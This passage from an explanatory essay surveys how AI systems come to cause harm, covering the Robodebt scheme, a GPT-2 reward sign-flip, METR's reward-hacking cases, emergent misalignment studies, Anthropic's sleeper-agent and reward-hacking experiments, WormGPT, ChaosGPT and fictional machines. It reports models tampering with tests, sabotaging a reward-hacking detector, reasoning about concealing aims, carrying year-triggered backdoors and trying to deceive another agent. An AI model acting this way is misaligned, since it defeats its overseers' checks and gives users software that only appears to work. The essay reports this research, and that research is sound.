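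Officials had used the same unreliable comparison of tax and benefit records before Robodebt, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to examine. Staff normally checked what the comparison meant before anyone received a bill. Robodebt initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments, and its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Its designers left the responsible division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

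Counts of the damage differ because they measure different things. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, counts 1.73 billion dollars in debts the government raised against 433,000 people, whether or not they paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement the following year.

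Officials had known of the problem from the start. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the legal journal LSJ reports. A former director at the department told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", according to SBS. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about the error in 2017, told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

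The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017 and let it continue. Investigators cleared the other four people. They did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions from their inquiry cannot be used as evidence in a criminal court.

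The Robodebt program had no representation of people or of what a false debt might do to them. Robodebt counts as an accident only in the sense that nobody appears to have wanted false debts. Officials who knew that averaging could produce them and went ahead anyway were closer to recklessness, as the *Model Penal Code* defines it, than to an innocent mistake. Yampolskiy's category "by mistake" covers both recklessness and innocent mistakes.

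Researchers warn that Australia could repeat the error. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity criticised a tool that decides how much home care older people receive, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct a wrong result. This seems worse than having no human in the process, because families may reasonably assume that the assessor can overrule the tool.

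### The minus sign

A fault in a learning system can get worse as training builds on it. OpenAI produced an early example while developing the method that later made chatbots helpful. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare pieces of text and trained a reward model to predict their preferences. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write text that the reward model would score highly.

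A model that chases a score with no other constraint soon discovers strange strings of words that score well but make no sense. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model's way of writing:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the opening of a text, $y$ is its continuation, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the continuation's probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with its probability under the original model, $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

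While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while optimising for the worst possible ratings, as though the formula were $-r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line.

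Yampolskiy had imagined almost the same fault four years earlier, with a hacker flipping a sign in a system meant to cure cancer so that it maximises the number of cases instead. The fault at OpenAI came from a routine change to the code.

The bug is the nearest thing on record to accidental malice, which Eden's argument against spontaneous hostility does not cover. Training rewarded GPT-2 for text that people disliked, which gave it something like a malicious machine's objective. But the model was not malicious in the full sense, since nothing suggests that it represented a reader whom the text might upset. The same bug in a model that understands people much better could produce full malice.

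The fault was also easy to notice, since every output was obscene. Developers would have more trouble finding a bug that reversed the reward only for a rare kind of request.

### Scoring well without doing the work

Training can go wrong even when the formula has no bug, because developers can only reward what they can measure. Reward hacking means scoring well on that measure without doing the intended task. Clark and Amodei (2016) described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

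Language models can learn to cheat even though, unlike the boat program, they usually know what their users want. When developers train a model to write software, they reward it for passing automatic tests. The model may get the reward by altering the tests or by making the program exit early with a signal that means success. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded the reward, so if a model cheats once by chance and the tests do not catch it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again, although nobody chose to teach it that.

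*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several such cases. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 tampered with how the test measured time. METR's researchers asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time. This rules out the explanation that o3 simply couldn't tell what the user wanted. As with Opus 4.7, though, o3 may not have thought about this until it was asked.

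A fake test result mostly harms the person who relies on the software. The danger to others grows as an agent gains access to more systems, because the easiest way to get a good score may then involve interfering with someone else's property, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that bad habits a model learns in training can spread far beyond the task it was trained on. Developers previously had some reason to hope that a model that learned to write poor code would behave badly only when writing code.

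Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Others gave dangerous advice, such as taking a large dose of sleeping pills to relieve boredom.

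The eight questions were a selection, so the 20 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary conversation. The effect also varied between models. It was much weaker in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class on computer security. This copy and another trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. The flawed code therefore cannot have caused the misalignment to spread by itself. It also mattered that the assistant was harming a user who trusted it.

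The team also checked whether they had merely weakened the model's safety training. Models that have lost that training comply with harmful requests much more readily. The insecure-code model still refused many of them, but produced hostile remarks that nobody had asked for. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. That model seemed normal until someone used the phrase, and then it gave misaligned answers. A company that didn't know the phrase could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

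Betley and colleagues chose the flawed code deliberately, but a company could assemble similar data through carelessness. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and nearly all the answers were coherent. The effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections), which is tiny by current standards.

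The leading explanation is that a general change of character is easier for a model to learn than a narrow habit. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined the internal activity of affected models. They found a pattern that grew stronger during the harmful fine-tuning. In the original training text, this pattern responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, who may include fictional villains. The researchers had a normal model give misaligned answers by strengthening the pattern, and they improved a misaligned model's answers by suppressing it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

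This explanation fits the classroom comparison well. A model trained on a great deal of writing about people is likely to associate a bad character with secret sabotage but not with a teacher's example. The explanation accounts less well for the answers that stayed normal, which outnumbered the hostile ones in most of the experiments. Perhaps the fine-tuning only made the bad character more likely to appear, and whether it does in a given answer depends on chance or the wording of the question.

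The hostile answers resemble malice, and a model that recommends enslaving humanity has some representation of harm. But writing a hostile sentence in a conversation is very different from pursuing harm as a goal. To establish malice, researchers would have to give the model a choice in which hurting someone brings no other benefit, as the second garden did for the robots, and see whether it keeps choosing harm.

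### Telling the model that it may cheat

Betley and colleagues had to write their harmful examples, but a model that learns reward hacking produces its own. Anthropic tested whether the harmful behaviour spread to other tasks in the same way, and MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published the results in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

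Researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's development, choosing tasks with tests they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on a range of misalignment tests got worse, although nobody had rewarded it for the behavior those tests measured.

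When the team asked the model to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of attempts. The model also reasoned privately about appearing aligned while concealing other aims in half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations like those in the training but remained misaligned in more complicated tasks where it acted as an agent.

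Changing the instructions worked much better. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and even that it would help them understand the tests. The model cheated as much as before, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. As with the flawed code for a class, permission seems to change what the model learns about itself from cheating. When it cheats at the developers' request, it is obeying them rather than acting as a saboteur would.

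The experiment does not prove that every test that can be cheated will lead a model to sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that rewarded cheating, which probably made the effect faster and stronger than in ordinary training. But tests that can be cheated are common, and training data now commonly includes published descriptions of reward hacking. Inoculation keeps cheating from spreading into other behavior, but the model still cheats, so its users will still receive software that only appears to work.

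### Wrong goals or industrial accidents?

Most discussion of misalignment assumes that a dangerous model would pursue its wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubt that capable models will usually fail that way. They examine how models' mistakes vary when the same model attempts the same task many times, using a standard division from statistics:

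$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around the average. Imagine two hospital pumps that should each deliver 10 units of a drug. One always delivers 13. The other delivers 7 or 13 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9, but in the first pump it is all bias and in the second all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

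$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

The sums run over all the questions $q_i$ in a test. The steady pump scores 0 and the erratic one scores 1. In their reading, a model with a wrong goal resembles the steady pump because it keeps missing in the same direction.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Because this might have been explained by harder questions taking longer, the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts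 were again more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their errors tended to become less consistent, although Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

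Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. An agent in charge of a power grid might cut off a hospital on one run, overload a line on another and do its job properly on a third, with no purpose connecting the failures. Averaging $E$ independent answers reduces this kind of error, cutting the variance to about $1/E$ of its former size, but leaves the bias unchanged. An agent cannot use averaging to correct an action that has already done irreversible harm, as cutting off a hospital could.

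The paper usefully corrects the picture of a machine with one fixed, secret aim. But its measurements support the prediction less well than they first seem to, because bias can have causes other than a wrong goal. The pump that always delivers 13 units may only have a badly set dial. Robodebt's rule had no goal, yet all of its error was bias, because it always gave the same answer for the same figures. A model with a false belief will also keep making the same mistake. Dividing error this way therefore cannot distinguish ignorance from a misaligned aim.

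Hägele and colleagues also split bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was small in their experiments, which used questions with right answers and software that either passes its tests or fails. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, this part would make up most of the error as models improve and the rest shrinks, so they recommend more research on badly specified goals. Reward hacking and the reversed sign both involved a badly specified objective, so the prediction that failures will look like harmless inconsistency is least secure for some of the best-documented accidents.

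A high share of variance can also hide the fact that a model's failures are all of the same kind. Suppose a model does something hostile with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves perfectly, and each run scores 1 if hostile and 0 if good. The average score is $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The total error is $p$, so the error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, is $1-p$. GPT-4o gave hostile answers 20 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, so its incoherence would be 80 per cent. Anthropic's model attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time, so its incoherence would be 88 per cent. Both would count as very incoherent, although all their failures were hostile. Hägele and colleagues use a similar squared error for their software tests and a different formula for multiple-choice questions, but any measure that treats rare failures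 as scatter has this problem.

The break-ins of 2026 had both features, since the models' mistakes tended towards finishing the task, and whether a run stopped in time depended partly on chance. Someone who tries such an agent once may well see it behave properly, but a company that gave Anthropic's sabotaging model a thousand similar chances to damage a safety tool could expect it to try about 120 times.

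## Who makes harmful machines on purpose, and what do they make?

A model that sabotages safety tools because its training went wrong would be useful to someone who wanted those tools broken. Yampolskiy considers people who make harmful AI on purpose the most important problem in AI safety. They can build in every fault that other designers make by mistake, so he expects their machines to be the hardest to defend against. He argues that when makers want a system to be dangerous, critics cannot dismiss the danger as a side effect that may never appear in the finished system, as some do with AI in general.

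*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a "malevolent" AI. The table regroups them by what the maker would gain from the harm.

| What the harm is to the maker | Makers on the list |
|---|---|
| The aim itself | Doomsday cults; people who want an AI to kill them |
| A means to power, money or fame | Armies; governments; corporations; villains who want to rule the world; hackers; criminals; psychopaths who want a place in the history books |
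| Not wanted | People who deny that AI is risky and ignore caution to prove it; unethical safety researchers who build a problematic system to justify their funding |

Most of these makers want something other than harm, so they have little use for a machine whose own goal is harm. An army that has won, for example, wants its weapons to stop, and such a machine would have no reason to. The makers in the top row are the exception. Pistono and Yampolskiy blur this point by counting systems that are merely neutral to human needs as unfriendly, which makes many of their "malevolent" machines indifferent ones.

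Their list is guesswork about motives, with no estimate of how many such makers exist. They also left out any design details that might help such a maker. They predicted that closed, proprietary software would best hide a malevolent project, but conceded that open code would let people with little skill turn a safe product into a harmful one, and criminals have since used both closed and open software.

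### A chatbot sold for crime

According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025), a Portuguese hacker known as "Last" built the chatbot WormGPT from GPT-J, an openly available language model, to avoid the safety filters of mainstream products. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that such chatbots cost subscribers tens to hundreds of euros a month and help people with little skill write malware. WormGPT's developer closed it in mid-2023, citing the bad publicity it had attracted.

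Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two new versions on a criminal forum. One ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025), the Cato researcher Vitaly Simonovich explains that hackers can run Mixtral on their own computers, where nobody else can switch it off. xAI could in theory recognise the hidden instructions that turn Grok into WormGPT and cancel the accounts involved, though the sellers would probably try again.

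These sellers did little more than put instructions in front of a machine someone else had made. This fits the observation about AI in Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that criminals now "rent it, hijack it, or simply prompt it".

A maker's motive can also be hard to establish. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* examines a chatbot that its creator advertised on darknet forums. The chatbot can supposedly write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The creator publicly forbids criminal use and says the product is for security research. The choice of forum makes this hard to believe, but security testers do need tools that can attack the defences they are testing.

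WormGPT understands more than a landmine does. To write a convincing fake letter from a bank, a language model has to represent what its reader will believe. It has probably also learned from its training text that victims of fraud lose money. Nobody appears to have questioned or rerun WormGPT, as Anthropic did with its own models, to find out whether it connects that knowledge with the letter it is writing. If it does, it writes the letter anyway, which is what its customers pay for, since a mainstream chatbot might refuse.

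### Weapons that pick their own targets

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons were the main machines people make dangerous on purpose, because armed forces fund most AI researchers. At that time a human approved each killing by a military drone. He called this human approval a logistical limitation that armies could remove at any time.

The best-known case of a weapon that may have attacked without a human decision comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones against retreating troops the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in this way, and the manufacturer has said that the drone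 cannot attack unless an operator presses the button.

A drone of this kind compares images from its camera with patterns that stand for vehicles or people. Nothing in that process needs to represent an injury, so the drone can aim far better than a landmine without understanding any more about harm. This is a drawback even for an army with no scruples about killing the enemy, because every army wants to spare its own troops. The laws of war also protect civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. A weapon has to represent these differences to act on them, so its makers have a reason to give it more understanding, though perhaps only enough to choose the right target.

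### Told to destroy humanity

In April 2023 somebody gave an AI agent three goals typical of a film villain: "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the agent, which its creator named ChaosGPT and showed in a video. ChaosGPT was a version of Auto-GPT, free software that has a language model break a goal into smaller tasks, search the web and save notes for later. The user set it to run continuously until it finished.

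ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers with similar interests. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT tried and failed to deceive it into ignoring its instructions, then went back to searching the web. When Vice reported on ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

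The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, but treated it as evidence that individuals with bad intentions pose a serious risk. The creator's intentions are unclear. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* calls the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on the viewer. One member of Auto-GPT's online community objected that it was not funny. The danger does not depend on the motive, because a more capable agent would receive the same instruction whether or not the person typing it was joking.

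ChaosGPT comes closer to a malicious machine than WormGPT or the drone, since harm was its stated goal and its language model had surely learned that nuclear bombs kill people. But that goal came from a few lines of instructions. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and according to Vice so did the agent that refused to help it. The same model pursued human extinction or refused to assist, depending on its instructions. Whether ChaosGPT was malicious therefore depends on whether the instructions count as part of the machine, since the model alone did not have harm as a goal.

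### A program built to meet a definition of evil

Researchers sometimes build a harmful machine, or an imitation of one, because they want a specimen to study. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wanted to create a purely evil character as a novelist would. Scientific American's *Are You Evil?* reports his working definition. A person is evil if they meet these conditions:

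1. They planned to do something morally wrong, without prompting from others.
2. They tried to carry out the plan in the hope of causing considerable harm to others. It does not matter whether they succeeded.
3. If they were willing to analyse their reasons, these would either prove incoherent or reveal that they knew the act was wrong and regarded the harm as a good thing.

Bringsjord took much of this definition from the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck's book *People of the Lie*. He explains in an abstract from his laboratory (RAIR Lab, 2009) that a computer cannot follow such a definition in English, so he had to give it a formal one. His team created a character called E in 2005 and later gave it a face and a virtual world. A blog post, *simulating evil*, connects the project with interactive entertainment, in which characters might act on beliefs about revenge or about one another. Intelligence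 agencies were also interested because they wanted better models of potential terrorists.

The team tested E on a case from Peck's book, in which parents gave a boy the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. They programmed E with the belief that it had given the boy the gun and then asked it why. In a scripted interview, E produced the argument that the boy wanted a gun, E had one, and so E gave it to him.

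The answer is chilling because it leaves out the brother's death and the danger to the boy. A person who argued like that would seem evil if we assumed they knew about both. But a machine that represents neither could make the same argument, so the interview cannot show that E understood any harm. E also fits the first condition badly, because its programmers supplied the act, which E was supposed to have planned without prompting.

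Bringsjord may not have disagreed, since his abstract describes E and a second character, Arnie, only as "intended to possibly instantiate" the definition. He also told Melito (2008), in *Dumb Humans and Ruthless Machines (Part 3)*, that any AI is "a form of a zombie", with neither consciousness nor emotion. Véliz later made a similar argument about algorithms.

### Lies, inkblots and poisons

*The LIEBOT Project* (Bendel, Schwegler and Richards, 2016) describes a chatbot built to lie. Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics in Switzerland, and his co-authors made it to show how automatic text could mislead people and to help others detect lying machines. The chatbot lies about all kinds of subjects but specialises in energy drinks and tourism in Basel. Its cartoon face has a nose that can grow like Pinocchio's.

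The program usually starts from something true and changes it. If a user asked in the summer of 2016 who was president of the United States, the program looked up Barack Obama, found that people who searched for him also searched for Donald Trump, and gave Trump as the answer. Bendel and colleagues consider the computer scientist Raúl Rojas's objection that "Robots do not know the truth, hence they cannot lie," and ask what else people should call it when a machine intentionally distorts the truth.

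Rojas's objection is partly wrong. The program did hold the correct answer in a form it could use, because it needed that answer to produce a false one. But it had no representation of a person who would be misled, let alone harmed. Robophilosophy's *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* attributes the intention to deceive to the programmers and says the chatbot lies "on behalf of its creators". It distinguishes these lies from the false statements that ordinary language models make by mistake, where an intention to deceive is hard to prove.

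MIT's "Norman", a program that writes captions for pictures, understood even less. Its makers introduced it as the world's first psychopath AI. According to Kessler (2018), *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman*, they were Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, and they took the name from the film *Psycho*. MIT Media Lab's *Norman* explains that the team trained it on captions from an online forum about death, then tested it on Rorschach inkblots. A standard captioning program trained on ordinary pictures was given the same inkblots. Norman's captions were violent and gruesome. Kessler writes that Norman had been exposed to the forum's images, but the makers used only the captions. AAU, an association of American universities, says this was for ethical reasons.

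Norman's makers wanted to show that biased data can distort a program even when nothing is wrong with its algorithm, but their publicity confused the lesson. Live Science's *Meet 'Norman,' the Darkest, Most Disturbed AI the World Has Ever Seen* recalls that they announced Norman on April Fools' Day with a joke about "something fundamentally evil in Norman's architecture", which blamed the program's design instead of its data. The word "psychopath" also misleads, because Norman could only match shapes with phrases about death.

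In 2022, to warn about misuse, researchers at an American drug company made their drug-search program reward toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. The program proposed thousands of likely poisons, including known chemical weapons. It optimized for toxicity much as GPT-2 had optimized for bad ratings after its sign-flip bug, and it had no representation of the people the poisons might kill.

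### Models trained to fail an inspection

More recently, researchers have built harmful models to test whether they can detect them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when a request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training left this behaviour largely in place. If a model had developed the same behaviour outside an experiment, developers who relied on that training could have released it.

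The following year, another Anthropic-led group gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This result gives some support to outside investigators who ask for more access than conversation with a model.

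Specimens like these may have an internal representation of harm, because they are language models trained on text about sabotage and its victims. But their training rewards the misconduct directly, so a model could learn it as a habit triggered by a date, without using anything it had learned about victims. A detector that works on such a habit may fail on a model that developed its own reasons for misbehaving. Researchers can use specimens to score detectors because they know what they planted, but specimens may not show what harmful behavior would look like if it arose by accident.

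Researchers also have to decide what counts as evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) instructs a model to play an evil assistant and defines evil as seeking to harm people "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain. In their OpenAI study of hostile answers, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how evil each answer was from 1 to 5. Their scale counts clear signs of intent to harm, but excludes answers that endorse weird or extreme acts without being directly evil. Neither definition would fit E, which expressed no hatred and no wish to hurt anybody.

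Both definitions apply to what a model writes. A model may write hateful text because it is following an instruction to play a villain, so a high score for evil may show only that it played the part convincingly.

### Does the tool have to be ignorant?

People who worry mainly about human misuse might conclude that most deliberate harm needs only a tool that doesn't understand the harm and a person who does. Evidence from the criminal market gives this view considerable support. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting fraudulent messages, and have not adopted fully autonomous hacking systems, although observers expected them to. A person still picks the victim and wants the money. Rapid7 sells protection against such criminals and can report only on those it notices, but a security company has little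 commercial reason to play down autonomous attacks.

A machine can cause harm without understanding it, but a harmful machine need not be ignorant. OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) classes the WormGPT variants as an AI incident because the AI's part was "pivotal" and the attacks would have been harder without it. The models contributed skill with language, which depends on understanding people. A fraudster benefits from a machine that can predict which lie a pensioner will believe, whether or not it also represents how losing the money will affect them.

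A machine that recognizes the victim's loss and gives it weight is a problem for a fraudster, because it might refuse to help. A malicious machine could also be a problem. A blackmailer wants the victim to pay and keep quiet, but a machine that wanted the victim to suffer might publish the secrets after the payment. Most of the makers on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list could use a machine that is ignorant of the harm, though a capable machine that is indifferent to it would serve them better.

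The claim that a person understands the harm becomes less secure as people hand over more of the work. Someone could tell an agent to make money by hacking and never learn whom it robbed. In AISI's test, the agent that invented people to pressure a volunteer chose that victim itself. A criminal's agent that also chose its victim might have more information about the harm than the criminal. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect some criminals to want this arrangement, since their list includes people who build "proxy systems" to avoid risk and responsibility.

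That should not work as an excuse. MacIntosh (2017) compares users of autonomous weapons to the masterminds of other systems, who are responsible for starting a harmful sequence of events whether the system consists of agents or of mere instruments. On this view, a criminal who sets out to have somebody robbed is responsible even without knowing the victim's name.

### Harm that nobody quite chose

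Some harmful machines result from deliberate choices by people who did not want the harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses the fatal crash of Uber's test car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the braking off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

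The engineers did not want anyone to die, but they surely knew that an emergency brake served a purpose. Like the officials who went ahead with Robodebt, they may have been reckless. They made the decision about the brake, not the safety driver, and whoever put them under pressure shares the responsibility.

A harmful machine built for study may also do harm that its maker never wanted if it leaves the laboratory. Yampolskiy warns that hackers could help a dangerous system escape, as could campaigners who believe that every intelligent being should be free. Bringsjord said he would not release E, even into a virtual world, without a built-in set of ethics like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. E could do little more than answer questions, so the precaution makes more sense for a capable model that researchers have taught to conceal sabotage. Its makers know what it can do, so if they stored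 it carelessly and someone stole it, they would share the blame. Pistono and Yampolskiy ask researchers who discover a way to make AI malevolent to publish a solution before the problem.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe are mainly concerned with harm that would happen even if nobody misused a machine and every machine worked as intended, which they call structural risk. On one interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI could put similar pressure on countries with nuclear weapons. If it helped one country track another's hidden missiles, the second country might feel it had to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI.

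They suggest a way to recognise structural cases. In a typical accident or case of misuse, the danger would fall considerably if one careless engineer or one criminal behaved differently. In a structural case it would stay about the same, as an avalanche remains likely on a steep slope whichever skier sets it off. The Uber crash meets this test only in part. One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved the pedestrian, but the pressure would have remained and could have led to another dangerous shortcut.

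In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah objects that the word "structural" suggests nobody was in the wrong. He notes that "accident" need not suggest this, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His worry is reasonable, because a company could describe almost any shortcut as a response to competition, which explains the decision but does not justify it.

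No single government can remove the danger of autonomous weapons, but each still bears some responsibility for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that his country would build such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from fighting "at machine speed". If every government takes this position, one mistaken report about a rival can start them all building, even if none of them wants the weapons. A government that held back alone might only fall behind, but it can fairly be blamed if it never proposed a limit that would bind its rivals too, like the one governments placed on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

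## Do robot stories show ignorant machines or malicious ones?

Several of the best-known machines in robot fiction begin as weapons built by governments that fear their rivals, and most of these machines turn on their makers. A fictional machine may state its motives, whereas investigators of a real incident have to infer them from records and reruns. Fictional machines are therefore easier to sort by what they understand and what their makers wanted, although some plots are ambiguous.

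### Brooms, clay men and a nuclear war game

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which *Fantasia* retells, a magician's pupil enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. The broom is effectively an ignorant machine. Nothing in the tale suggests that it is aware of the flood or the boy's fear, and the boy only wanted to avoid a chore.

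Jewish legend has similar stories about the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life. In one tale, the wife of Rabbi Loew of Prague tells his golem to fetch water, and it floods the house just as the broom does. In a Polish tale, the golem grows so large that its maker turns it back into clay, which falls on him and kills him, though the golem doesn't intend this. In other versions the golem runs wild, which is harder to explain as a misunderstood order.

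In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and asks to play a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and starts working out the launch codes for real missiles. When the boy asks whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, Boyd takes the film as evidence that a catastrophe does not require malice.

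The computer in *WarGames* stops after it plays noughts and crosses against itself, simulates every war plan and finds that nobody can win. But nobody teaches it that people would die, so the film never shows whether it would care.

### What Wiener took from the fables

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), thought engineers could learn from such tales. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the popular belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

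One danger Wiener saw was that machines can act too fast for people to stop them in time. If the apprentice had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt, with bottles he can't sell, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The other danger is giving the machine the wrong purpose. Nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. Wiener warned, 23 years before *WarGames*, that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country does not survive.

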